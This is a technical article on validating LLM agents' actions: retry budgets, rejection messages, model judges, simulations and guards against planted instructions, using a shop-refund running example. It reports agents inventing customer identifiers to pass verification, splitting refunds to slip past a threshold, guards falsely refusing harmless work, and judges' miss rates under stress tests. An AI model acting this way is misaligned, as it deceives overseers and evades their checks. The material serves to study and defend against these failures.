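A list of legal actions can also go into the prompt before anything has failed. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) puts the current list in every prompt for an agent that plays text games and tells the model to copy one entry exactly. The harness still has to check the reply, since some of the illegal moves in *LLM CHESS* came right after the model requested the legal ones. The list should also include a way out, such as "escalate", so the model isn't forced to pick an action when none of the others suits the customer.

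### How many attempts to allow

The retry budget, k, is the number of proposals the harness considers for one decision. Suppose each proposal passes the check with probability p, independently of the others. All k proposals then fail with probability (1−p)^k. The harness always makes the first call, makes the second only if the first proposal failed, and so on, so the expected number of calls is

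```
1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^(k−1)  =  (1 − (1−p)^k) / p
```

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, all attempts fail in 0.1% of cases, and the harness makes 1.11 calls on average. In the earlier refund example, the model proposed the forbidden $80 in 60% of conversations, so p was 0.4. Three attempts would all fail 21.6% of the time, with 1.96 calls on average. Adding the rule to the prompt cut the forbidden proposals to 5%, which reduces the failures to about 0.01% and the average calls to 1.05. A prompt that is too unreliable to enforce a rule can therefore still greatly reduce retries and failures when a validator checks the actions.

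### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

These formulas assume that p is the same for every request. Suppose instead that 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard:

```
          share    p       four failures in a row
easy      90%      0.99    0.01^4 = 0.000001%
hard      10%      0.10    0.9^4  = 65.6%
```

If 90% of requests have a 99% chance of acceptance on each attempt and the other 10% have a 10% chance, the mean acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 90.1%. If every request had that mean probability, four attempts would all fail in about 0.01% of cases. With the mixed probabilities, four attempts all fail for 65.6% of the harder requests, or about 6.6% of all requests, which is nearly 700 times as high. The average number of calls rises only from 1.11 to 1.25, so a developer who watches that number could easily miss the problem. Raising the limit to ten attempts still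 leaves 3.5% of requests without an accepted action.

A request that has been rejected once is probably hard. Out of 1,000 requests, 99 fail at the first attempt, and 90 of those are hard. A second attempt on those 99 therefore succeeds only 18% of the time, although the average acceptance rate is 90%. After a rejection, the system should usually do something other than sample again.

*AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of synthetic records in which planted instructions hijack an agent, contains a real case with similar numbers. A model wrote the records, and code rejected those that did not parse or that used tools missing from the domain. For complete hijackings of a banking agent, the code accepted 256 records and rejected 2,160 before a cap on rejections stopped the job. It accepted 91.1% of the 13,484 records in all other categories. The model kept writing banking records in which the agent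 forwarded stolen data, but the banking domain had no tool for sending messages. The 256 accepted records show that other attacks were possible, so telling the model which tool was missing would probably have helped more than sampling again.

### What an error message should contain

An error message should first show whether the call was malformed or failed a precondition, because the two need different corrections. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses this distinction in a test of agents on planning tasks, such as moving traffic between servers. If a call names an unknown object or has the wrong number of arguments, the environment returns an error and the agent can continue. The episode ends if a well-formed action fails a precondition, because in a real system the action might be unsafe or impossible.

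When a call is malformed, the model should fix the syntax without changing the action. Rewriting the call doesn't help if a precondition fails, so the model has to choose another action or change the state first. A model that handles one error as if it were the other might drop a permitted refund because of a stray quotation mark, or keep reformatting the call for a forbidden refund.

In one example from the server task, an agent refers to a traffic bucket, `b4`, that doesn't exist. The error names `b4` and points to the tool that lists the real objects. In another, an agent tries to switch off a server that still carries traffic. The output is a line of logic notation showing that the load is 1 and should be 0. The facts are right, but a harness that lets the agent continue should put them into words and name the server. For the shop, the messages could look like this:

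```
malformed       Not executed. "amount" must be a number. Received "80 dollars".

precondition    Not executed. $80 exceeds the refundable balance of $50
                (paid $80, already refunded $30).

no legal form   Not executed. Delivered 41 days ago, and refunds end after 30.
                No amount is permitted. Explain this or escalate.
```

Each message begins with "Not executed" so the model has no reason to tell the customer that the money is on its way. The messages also include the current figures, because an agent may not look them up. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents whose instructions advised them to query the state when unsure, but the agents queried it before only 7.3% of their actions. The four models were older ones, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families.

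The message for day 41 rules out further refund proposals. This matters because models seldom recognise an impossible task on their own. They did so in only 32 of 360 episodes across all the set-ups in the same study. If code can show that no refund is legal, the harness should skip the remaining attempts.

### Do agents do better with an explanation?

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares denials with and without an explanation. Its validator checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. In one version, a denial states only that the call was not executed, while in the other it also names the failed rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The table shows how many simulated customer-service tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark the agents completed.

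| Model | No validator | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |

On average, the bare denial lowered scores by 3.8 points, and the explanation restored about half of that. The explanation also reduced repeated blocked calls and raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. However, the largest model did worse with it. Each agent attempted each task only once per version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

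Explaining a rejection helps little if the explanation gives the agent no new information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave one version of their agent a critic, a second call to the same model, which approved or rejected each action and gave a reason. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state. Failed preconditions ended 66% of the solvable episodes with the critic and 67% without it. Each rejected proposal counted against the agent's call limit, so the share of episodes that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%. Success did not improve for any of the four models. A code validator in the critic's place would have caught every failed precondition, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would then have recovered.

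### Tri-Guard: revise or refuse

A guard can also choose between asking for a revision and ending the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tri-Guard, a model trained to return one of three decisions on each proposed action: proceed, update or refuse. Because it checks for harmful requests and planted instructions, it is a model judge rather than a legality check.

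Tri-Guard is a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, trained on analyses that GPT-5.4 wrote for agent records. When it returns "update", the agent receives a written analysis of the problem and proposes a new action, which Tri-Guard also checks. Only the final version of the action enters the agent's permanent history, so rejected proposals don't fill the prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested it on 51 harmless tasks, each combined with 40 attacker instructions, which were placed either in the user's request or in a tool's result. The baselines included an agent without a guard and the same guard set-up with the untrained Qwen model. The figures are averages over four agents, first for attacks in the request and then for attacks in tool results.

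| Set-up | Attack succeeded | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 79.9% / 69.0% | 15.4% / 41.5% |
| Untrained Qwen as guard | 5.6% / 5.4% | 26.3% / 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 13.0% / 7.8% | 64.5% / 72.7% |

The untrained guard stopped more attacks, but agents with Tri-Guard completed more than twice as many of the original tasks. Counting only blocked actions would have made the less useful guard look better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's wording, because training also changed the guard's decisions. Agents refused more than half of the requests with the untrained guard, compared with 25% and 16% with Tri-Guard. Much of the gain probably came from Tri-Guard asking for a revision where the untrained guard would have ended the task.

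Tri-Guard also causes false rejections. On the harmless tasks in another benchmark, AgentHarm, a Qwen3-32B agent's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 17.0%, and its score fell from 86.3 to 72.5 out of 100.

Sun and colleagues allow three revisions per step, after which the run stops without executing the action. Of 1,885 update decisions, 93.4% led to "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision and another 4.1% after two. This suggests that a third revision rarely adds much, but the figures count refusals as resolved, so they don't show how often the agent found an acceptable action. The checks and revisions raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

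### Letting code choose the replacement

Code can also replace a rejected action without asking the model again. In *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*, Gürsun (2026) tested this on Wordle, where the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. If GPT-4.1-mini proposed a word that contradicted the earlier clues, code listed the remaining valid words and played the first one or a random one.

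The baseline agents had the same prompt but no check, and some also had examples of past successes. They often restated the clues correctly and then violated them, and the examples didn't help. The guided agent played 20 games in each of 30 rounds, and Gürsun switched on the replacement code only after the tenth round. The guided agent won more games than the baselines, in fewer turns, though Gürsun presents these gains only in charts.

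The figures for valid actions are harder to interpret. Gürsun reports that the method eliminates violations, but also that it immediately corrected "over 60%" of invalid guesses on average. Both claims can be true if the average includes the first ten rounds. Gürsun attributes most of the improvement in Wordle to the replacement code. That code can choose reasonable guesses by itself, so a comparison with a program that plays without the model would have shown how much the model contributed.

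In Wordle, any valid word is an acceptable replacement for a rejected guess, because a bad guess wastes only one turn. For order 1042, choosing the first valid refund from a sorted list would give the customer one cent. The shop could default to a lookup instead, but it should not let code choose a refund just because the rules allow it.

Sankar and colleagues restrict such replacements to changes that preserve the user's intent. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, code may reduce the 70 to 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount. Their search found a permitted change for 88 of 252 past denials caused by argument values, typically within 2 milliseconds. It has not yet run in a live agent. Deciding which changes preserve the intent is difficult. For example, a customer who asked for $80 may not accept $50 as settling the complaint.

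### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing after a rejection can be unsafe, because circumstances keep changing while the agent waits. If the validator rejects a cancellation because the order number is missing, the warehouse may ship the parcel before the request is corrected. If it rejects a malformed refund call on day 30, the customer may no longer qualify the next day. In a chemical plant, a reactor can keep heating up while the controller holds its last setting.

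Sometimes a harness does nothing even though nobody chose that response. In two runs that *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes, the agent reasoned that it should scroll, but the action that ran was "None". In one run, this happened because the agent's reply did not follow the required format. A log that records "None" as an ordinary action would hide such a failure.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails. In *AgentRewind* (2026), which studies how agents recover from failures, a model reviews every proposed action. If the reviewer returns an error or an unreadable reply, the harness blocks the action. This works for refunds, because the shop can still pay the next day, but it would be a bad rule for opening a cooling valve, which may not be safe to delay. Developers therefore have to choose a default for each action, and any fallback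 action needs its own legality check.

A temporary hold can make waiting safer. The shop could stop order 1042's shipment or record that the customer asked for the refund on day 30, then pass the case to staff. The staff member needs the original request, the proposed action, the failed rule and the facts behind the decision to avoid repeating the agent's work.

Passing every error to staff immediately would waste their time, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop computer tasks, typically in two steps. Those actions had already run, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often agents would recover after an action is blocked.

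Some cases should go to a person immediately because no revised call could succeed. In another experiment by Sankar and colleagues, the agents could read records but not change them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, even though the agents received explanations. Completion did not fall in telecom, where these tasks required no changes to records.

### Passing the check without meeting its purpose

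A detailed refusal can show the model how to get around a rule. Suppose the shop requires a photograph for refunds above $40, and the validator blocks a $50 refund with a message stating this threshold. The model could then issue one refund of $40 and another of $10. Both calls pass and the total stays within the refundable balance, but no one has seen a photograph. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because splitting the refund is an easy way to satisfy the message.

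The shop can close this gap by applying the threshold to the total refunded for the complaint. The validator must also check for the photograph in the shop's records, as it does for earlier refunds, and not rely on the model's call. Sankar and colleagues likewise do not let the model supply the customer's confirmation, and each confirmation covers one exact proposal and works only once.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found agents doing something similar in simulated airline and retail service. The agents had to verify the customer's identity, but they often invented user identifiers to get past this step. A model can invent an identifier without receiving an error message, so this doesn't show that the refusals caused the behaviour. The test by Sankar and colleagues weakly suggests that they might contribute. A model judge found policy violations in 5.6% of conversations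 with bare denials and 6.5% with explanations, but the difference is small and the judge can be wrong. Without a validator, the figure was 9.7%.

Withholding the reason for a rejection would make the rule harder to exploit but also make mistakes harder to correct. For most rules, the better remedy is a check that still works when the model is given its exact criteria. Fraud rules are an exception, because the model may repeat a threshold to the customer. For these rules, the message can just direct the model to escalate.

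### Loops, limits and logs

An agent can use up its budget without trying anything new. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, 21% of one web agent's actions were repetitions. The harness stops the run after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same page. *AgentRewind* stops after five submissions in a row fail on the same first criterion. It also tests returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint, which removes the later messages from the prompt.

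With a code validator, the harness can stop sooner, because a repeated forbidden call will get the same result if the relevant facts have not changed. A second identical rejection is therefore enough reason to try another response. If the harness counts only consecutive rejections, an agent that alternates a forbidden refund with a permitted lookup resets the counter every time. The shop should instead count all rejections for the customer's request and set a limit for the entire conversation.

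Agents are commonly limited to three or four proposals per decision. Vyas and Mercangöz allow four in their simulated plant. The exact limit matters less than what happens when the agent reaches it. Sah and colleagues let the agent revise a rejected action up to three times per turn, then executed its last proposal anyway so that the experiment could continue. They counted any resulting violations, but a shop with that setting would pay a rejected $80 refund if the agent kept proposing it. In their tests, agents completed at most about 21% of tasks in which an action had been blocked, and almost none in the harder retail settings. Blocks probably occur more often in difficult tasks, so these figures may understate how well agents recover from a single block.

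For each attempt, the log should contain the model's original text, the parsed action, the facts the validator read, the rule and its version, and the message returned. It should also record what the agent did next and how the request ended. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, has useful categories for the agent's next step, including repeating the call unchanged, changing its parameters, looking up the correct value, switching tools and giving up.

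The shop can then calculate the acceptance rate for each rule, tool and type of request, which would reveal the hard 10% that is obscured in the overall average. If one rule causes most rejections, staff should review a sample of the blocked actions. The model may be misinterpreting the rule, or the rule may be blocking permitted refunds, in which case allowing more retries would only delay the customer.

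## What can fixed rules not check, and do model judges or simulations fill the gap?

Suppose the customer with order 1042 asks only how to clean the product, and the agent proposes a $50 refund. The parcel arrived 12 days ago, $50 is still refundable and the order belongs to this customer. Every precondition holds, so the validator accepts the call even though the customer didn't ask for a refund.

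Legality limits the damage from such a choice. With the right limit in code, a refund on this order can cost the shop at most $50, however badly the model chooses:

```
loss from one accepted action  ≤  largest loss from any action in A(s)
```

But the limit doesn't rank the actions below it. If the agent made the same mistake on 1,000 similar orders, every refund would pass and the shop would lose $50,000.

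Code could check for a request if customers had to submit a form. When they describe their problem in a chat, a person or a model has to interpret what they wrote. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a language model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The $50 refund would count as unrelated.

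Other legal actions fit the request but turn out badly because of what happens next. A harness can try to catch these by simulating the action first.

### Five validators in a simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model judge, a simulation and coded checks in OperAItor. Their simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In each of 20 scenarios, one to three things go wrong, such as a pump stopping or a drum leaking. The agent can change controller targets and the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request operations such as emergency cooling. Each proposal can contain up to three commands. If conditions get bad enough, a protective interlock stops the plant.

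Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios and lost $399,000 in total compared with fault-free operation. Vyas and Mercangöz assumed a charge of $20,000 per stop, which accounts for $360,000 of the loss, so the total mostly reflects the number of stops.

Code first rejects any proposal that is malformed or out of range. What happens next depends on the set-up:

| Set-up | Further check |
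|---|---|
| Executability only | None |
| Model judge | A second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal |
| Digital twin | A copy of the plant runs the proposal for 30 simulated minutes |
| Evidence and authority | Code checks a written record that the agent submits with the action |
| Evidence, authority and projection | The same code checks, then a 30-minute simulation |

The judge is instructed to assess whether the action addresses the suspected fault, moves the process in the right direction, stays away from protective limits and is proportionate. The judge has no simulator, so it works from a description of the plant.

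The digital twin accepts a proposal if the simulated plant returns to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off important new alarms. If no proposal passes, the harness runs the best one that improves on doing nothing, even if it only delays a stop.

For the evidence and authority checks, the agent must cite measurements from the harness's log, name the hazard and list the procedural steps it has completed. A model's diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. Code then tests whether the plant's current operating mode permits the action. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve, for instance, requires pressure readings and a recovery plan. These checks are preconditions, like those for a refund, and don't predict what the action will do.

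The projection adds a prediction. It measures how close each variable comes to its protective limit, which for an upper limit is

```
margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)
```

The reactor normally runs at 335.7 kelvin, and an interlock acts at 348. A predicted 342 kelvin leaves 6 of the normal 12.3 kelvin between them, a margin of 0.49. The check rejects an action if the simulation crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below what it would be without the action. If the reactor would reach 342 kelvin without the action and 345 with it, the action fails because the margin drops from 0.49 to 0.24. An action that only delays a stop also fails, whereas the digital twin might run it.

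The agent can make up to four proposals per decision and gets feedback after each rejection. If all four fail, the plant keeps its current settings unless the digital twin has found an improvement.

### How much the validators added

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop. In the first row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it made one decision per fault and another only if a new top-priority alarm went off or another pump failed.

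| Model | No validator | Model judge | Digital twin | Evidence and authority | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In Vyas and Mercangöz's results for GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Without a validator, each model had seven stops, down from 18, and recovered between $233,000 and $235,000 of the loss. With a validator, the models had five to eight stops and recovered between $209,000 and $265,000.

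Few failures remained that the validators could have prevented. Almost every set-up failed in seven scenarios, four with a failed condenser and three with a leaking drum. In a separate analysis of the four condenser failures, Vyas and Mercangöz tried the available actions one at a time, and none kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a validator that only accepts or rejects actions can't propose one.

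Llama 3.2 3B gained the most, going from 13 stops to seven with the evidence and authority checks. Blocking bad actions doesn't explain the whole gain. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the Llama agent without checks did nothing, so there was no action to block. With the checks, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the required record may have led the model to a usable command, and the feedback after rejections may have helped. The set-ups with checks also included a planning step by a language model, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

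Validation did seem to prevent harm when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. In one scenario, the drum that collects the column's distilled liquid was leaking. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which is a permitted command, and the controller drained the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. When the digital twin checked its actions, the agent instead lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. Together, these changes kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

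More information in the prompt did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz added operating manuals and process descriptions in six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed. In several trials, the model still proposed drawing more liquid from a drum that was already draining.

Compared with no validator, there were two more stops each with the judge for Llama and for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions, but one fewer for GPT-5 nano with single decisions. The judge approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that could have helped. Because it was the same model as the agent, it may have made the same mistakes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance.

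### What the simulation had that a real plant lacks

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, but a real twin has to estimate its starting state from sensors. One of the OperAItor faults makes a sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A twin that relied on this sensor could start its simulation at 3.0 bar when the reactor was at 4.2 bar, just below the 4.35 bar at which the plant stops.

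The plant was also paused while the agent and the validator worked. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds per decision without a validator, 20 with the judge, 28 with the evidence checks and 118 with the twin. Qwen3 8B, on local hardware, took an average of 398 seconds with the evidence checks and projection. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the unattended plant stops about seven minutes later, so on a running plant Qwen's average decision would have arrived only seconds before the shutdown.

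Fees mattered less, since all 100 of GPT-5 nano's single-decision runs together cost $1.58. Across 20 scenarios, the model used 0.9 million tokens without a validator, 2.7 million with the judge and 8.0 million with the evidence checks and projection.

The number of proposals a validator rejects is weak evidence of how good it is. With repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal only 3% of the time, because it initially required a full recovery. The evidence checks often rejected records that were incomplete, such as those missing a procedural step, when the action itself may have been sound.

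Simulating the unrequested $50 refund on a copy of the shop's accounts would reveal nothing wrong, because the agent's mistake was misreading the customer's message.

### Looking for evidence against an action

A check can miss such a mistake if it looks only for reasons to approve. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the guests. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

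Their method, BLACKSWAN, has the agent's own model try to refute each action that would change data:

1. **Expect.** The model writes down what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that expectation could turn out false, before looking anything up.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence with calls that only read data, then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle yet.

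If even one suspicion is confirmed, the action does not run and the model drafts another action. For the $50 refund, an obvious suspicion would be that the customer did not ask for a refund, and the conversation would confirm it.

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests in nine simulated apps. The table shows the share of tasks that a Qwen3.5-27B agent completed on AppWorld's harder split, with and without thinking mode.

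| Method | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Strongest baseline | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With thinking on, BLACKSWAN scores 14.9 percentage points above the strongest baseline, the published score of ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of an action. With thinking off, it scores 25.2 points above the strongest baseline, ACE, which gives the agent a list of strategies drawn from practice tasks. The 25.2-point gap is partly due to each agent receiving only one worked example. With three examples, ACCORD's score without thinking rose from about 55% to 69%, while BLACKSWAN's barely changed, leaving BLACKSWAN about 12 points ahead of ACCORD.

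Much of the benefit seems to come from writing the suspicions down first. In a further test with thinking off, BLACKSWAN completed 81.6% of tasks. It completed 76.0% when the model listed what had to be true instead of what could be wrong, and about 73% with either question when the model didn't write a list before testing. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to raise only the ones it can easily settle.

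Before the agent declares a task finished, BLACKSWAN also checks what is still missing. A permission rule can't do this because it runs only when the agent proposes an action. BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Many of the rejected actions may have been wrong, so these aren't false rejection rates. The rejections help explain the cost, which was 1.5 to 9.4 times that of an agent without verification on three of the four models tested.

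BLACKSWAN also can't enforce a limit, because after three redrafts the harness runs the last one even if the model has found evidence against it. Oh and colleagues also note that an ambiguous request can raise the same doubt with every new draft. In those cases, the agent should ask the user.

### How often model judges are wrong

Whether an action is authorised can depend on a single sentence. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence for it. For example, a refund might be authorised while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A judge that always approves refunds, or always refuses them, therefore gets half of the cases wrong.

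In one test, eight model judges classified 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies, got all 160 right. Three others approved between six and 17 forbidden actions and refused between eight and 15 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content and was included as a control, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, which shows that a content filter is a poor check on whether an action is permitted.

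On 1,215 requests under formal access policies, Safeguard did much worse. It refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, while Qwen3.5-27B refused ten and approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. Ordinary policy engines had supplied the correct answers, so a developer whose rules are already formal should run the engine and use the judge only for permissions written only in prose.

A judge can also look strict because code can't parse its replies. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured review, it blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks happened because code couldn't parse the verdict. Only ten of the 80 lawful actions went through. Enforcing the review's schema during generation raised the number of lawful actions let through to 71, and all the forbidden actions were still blocked in that run. In repeated runs with the schema, up to six forbidden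 actions got through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results from real use of a Claude model that reviews the coding agent's riskier actions in place of a person. The model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

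In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history. A judge could make the same mistake by approving a refund when a customer writes "please sort this out" without mentioning one.

Anthropic gives this judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Including them made the judge worse at catching unauthorised actions, possibly because the agent's reasoning was persuasive. Without them, however, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. For a refund, code can check the order number against the database.

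Miss rates depend heavily on the test cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81.0% of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of 111 authorised ones. These figures are second-hand. Some of the missed actions never reached the judge, because auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without review. Among the actions that reached it, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

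Human reviewers can miss more dangerous commands than a model does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands, and the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because their own data wasn't at risk. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

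Judges also struggle to tell whether an agent has finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, judges tended to take a long series of calls as proof of success even when none had changed anything. Reminding GPT-4o that read-only calls can't complete such a task raised its score only to 0.537. A few lines of code could check whether any call had changed data.

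Judges may miss more failures when agents are more capable. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol judged code patches from eight agent configurations and accepted between 9.4% and 57.6% of the failed patches, depending on the configuration. After adjusting for differences between tasks, judges made this mistake more often with agents that solved more problems. The judges reviewed finished patches rather than actions about to run, but a team that upgrades its agent should still retest its judge.

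### Trading missed violations for false rejections

A developer can make a judge stricter or combine it with another check. A check misses a share m of bad actions and refuses a share f of good ones. For the second of two checks, m2 and f2 are the same shares, calculated only over the actions that reach it.

```
                           misses                 false rejections
either check can block     m1 × m2                f1 + (1 − f1) × f2
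both checks must object    m1 + (1 − m1) × m2     f1 × f2
```

Adding a second check that can also block actions can only reduce misses and increase false rejections. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and rejected 2.3% of safe ones. When a model judge reviewed everything the rules had not blocked, misses fell to 0.8% and false rejections rose to 9.0%. On an independent set of cases, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false rejections rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

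Adding a second check can block many more lawful requests when the first check is already accurate. When Jing and colleagues placed Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B on the formal policies, Safeguard caught the one wrong approval but also refused 171 lawful requests that Qwen had approved.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action only if two stages both flag it. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. It missed 6.6% of unauthorised actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reasons at length about the flagged actions. With both stages, auto mode missed 17% of unauthorised actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. By these figures, the second stage cleared about 95% of the ordinary actions that the first had flagged by mistake, but also about 11% of the unauthorised ones that the first had caught.

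Which setting is better depends on how common bad proposals are and what each error costs. Suppose a shop's judge had the same error rates as auto mode, and 100 out of 10,000 proposed refunds a day were unjustified:

| | Unjustified refunds paid | Justified refunds refused |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 7 | 842 |
| Both stages | 17 | 40 |

Using only the first stage would stop about ten more unjustified refunds but refuse about 800 more justified ones, or 77 for each extra unjustified refund stopped. If an unjustified refund costs $50 and staff spend $3 sorting out each false rejection, the shop should use both stages, because dropping the second would save about $520 in refunds but add about $2,400 in staff time. For an action that could cost $5,000, using only the first stage would be cheaper. If 10% of the proposals were unjustified instead of 1%, there would be only about seven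 extra false rejections for each extra unjustified refund stopped.

Different models can make opposite errors on the same task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs before it starts work. A trained RoBERTa model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it left in place more of the risky permissions that the agent didn't need.

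Some false rejections follow a pattern that a developer can correct. In *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check tool calls before they run, 43.6% of the false rejections were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A refund tool is sensitive, so a shop testing a judge should include many ordinary refunds.

Giving the judge better information can reduce one kind of error without raising the other as much. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised judge caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic does not report how false rejections changed. For the unrequested $50 refund, the most useful information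 is the customer's own messages.

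## When is a longer prompt better value than a validator?

A shop that puts its refund rule in the prompt pays for that text on every model call, including calls that don't concern refunds. A validator costs money to write and maintain, and each rejection requires another model call. Which is cheaper depends on the price of tokens, how often the model breaks the rule and how much a broken rule costs.

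### The break-even in tokens

Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the rates that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A call with 3,000 tokens in and 300 out then costs

```
3,000 × $0.000002 + 300 × $0.00001  =  $0.006 + $0.003  =  $0.009
```

If the validator accepts 95% of proposals and the harness retries until one passes, each decision takes about 1.053 calls on average (1/0.95). The retries add about $0.00047 per decision, which is the price of 237 input tokens. The actual cost is slightly higher because a retry's prompt also contains the rejected reply and the error message.

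Adding the rule to the prompt of an agent that already has a validator can pay for itself by preventing retries. Let c be the cost of a call, t the price of an input token, and p₀ and p₁ the acceptance rates without and with the added text. Then n tokens of text lower the total cost when

```
(c + n·t) / p₁  <  c / p₀        that is, when   n  <  (c/t) · (p₁/p₀ − 1)
```

With these prices, c/t is 4,500 tokens. If acceptance is already 95%, added text that prevented every rejection would have to be shorter than 237 tokens to save money, and text that raised acceptance to 99% would have to be shorter than about 190. In the earlier refund example, one sentence of about 20 tokens raised acceptance from 40% to 95%. Up to 6,187 tokens would have been worth paying for to get that improvement.

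These calculations assume one model call per decision. If a conversation takes ten calls and only one proposes a refund, the shop pays for the refund rules ten times, and the limit of 237 tokens falls to about 24. Long rules for rare actions are therefore expensive to keep in the prompt. The harness can put the details in the rejection message instead, so that the shop pays for them only after a mistake.

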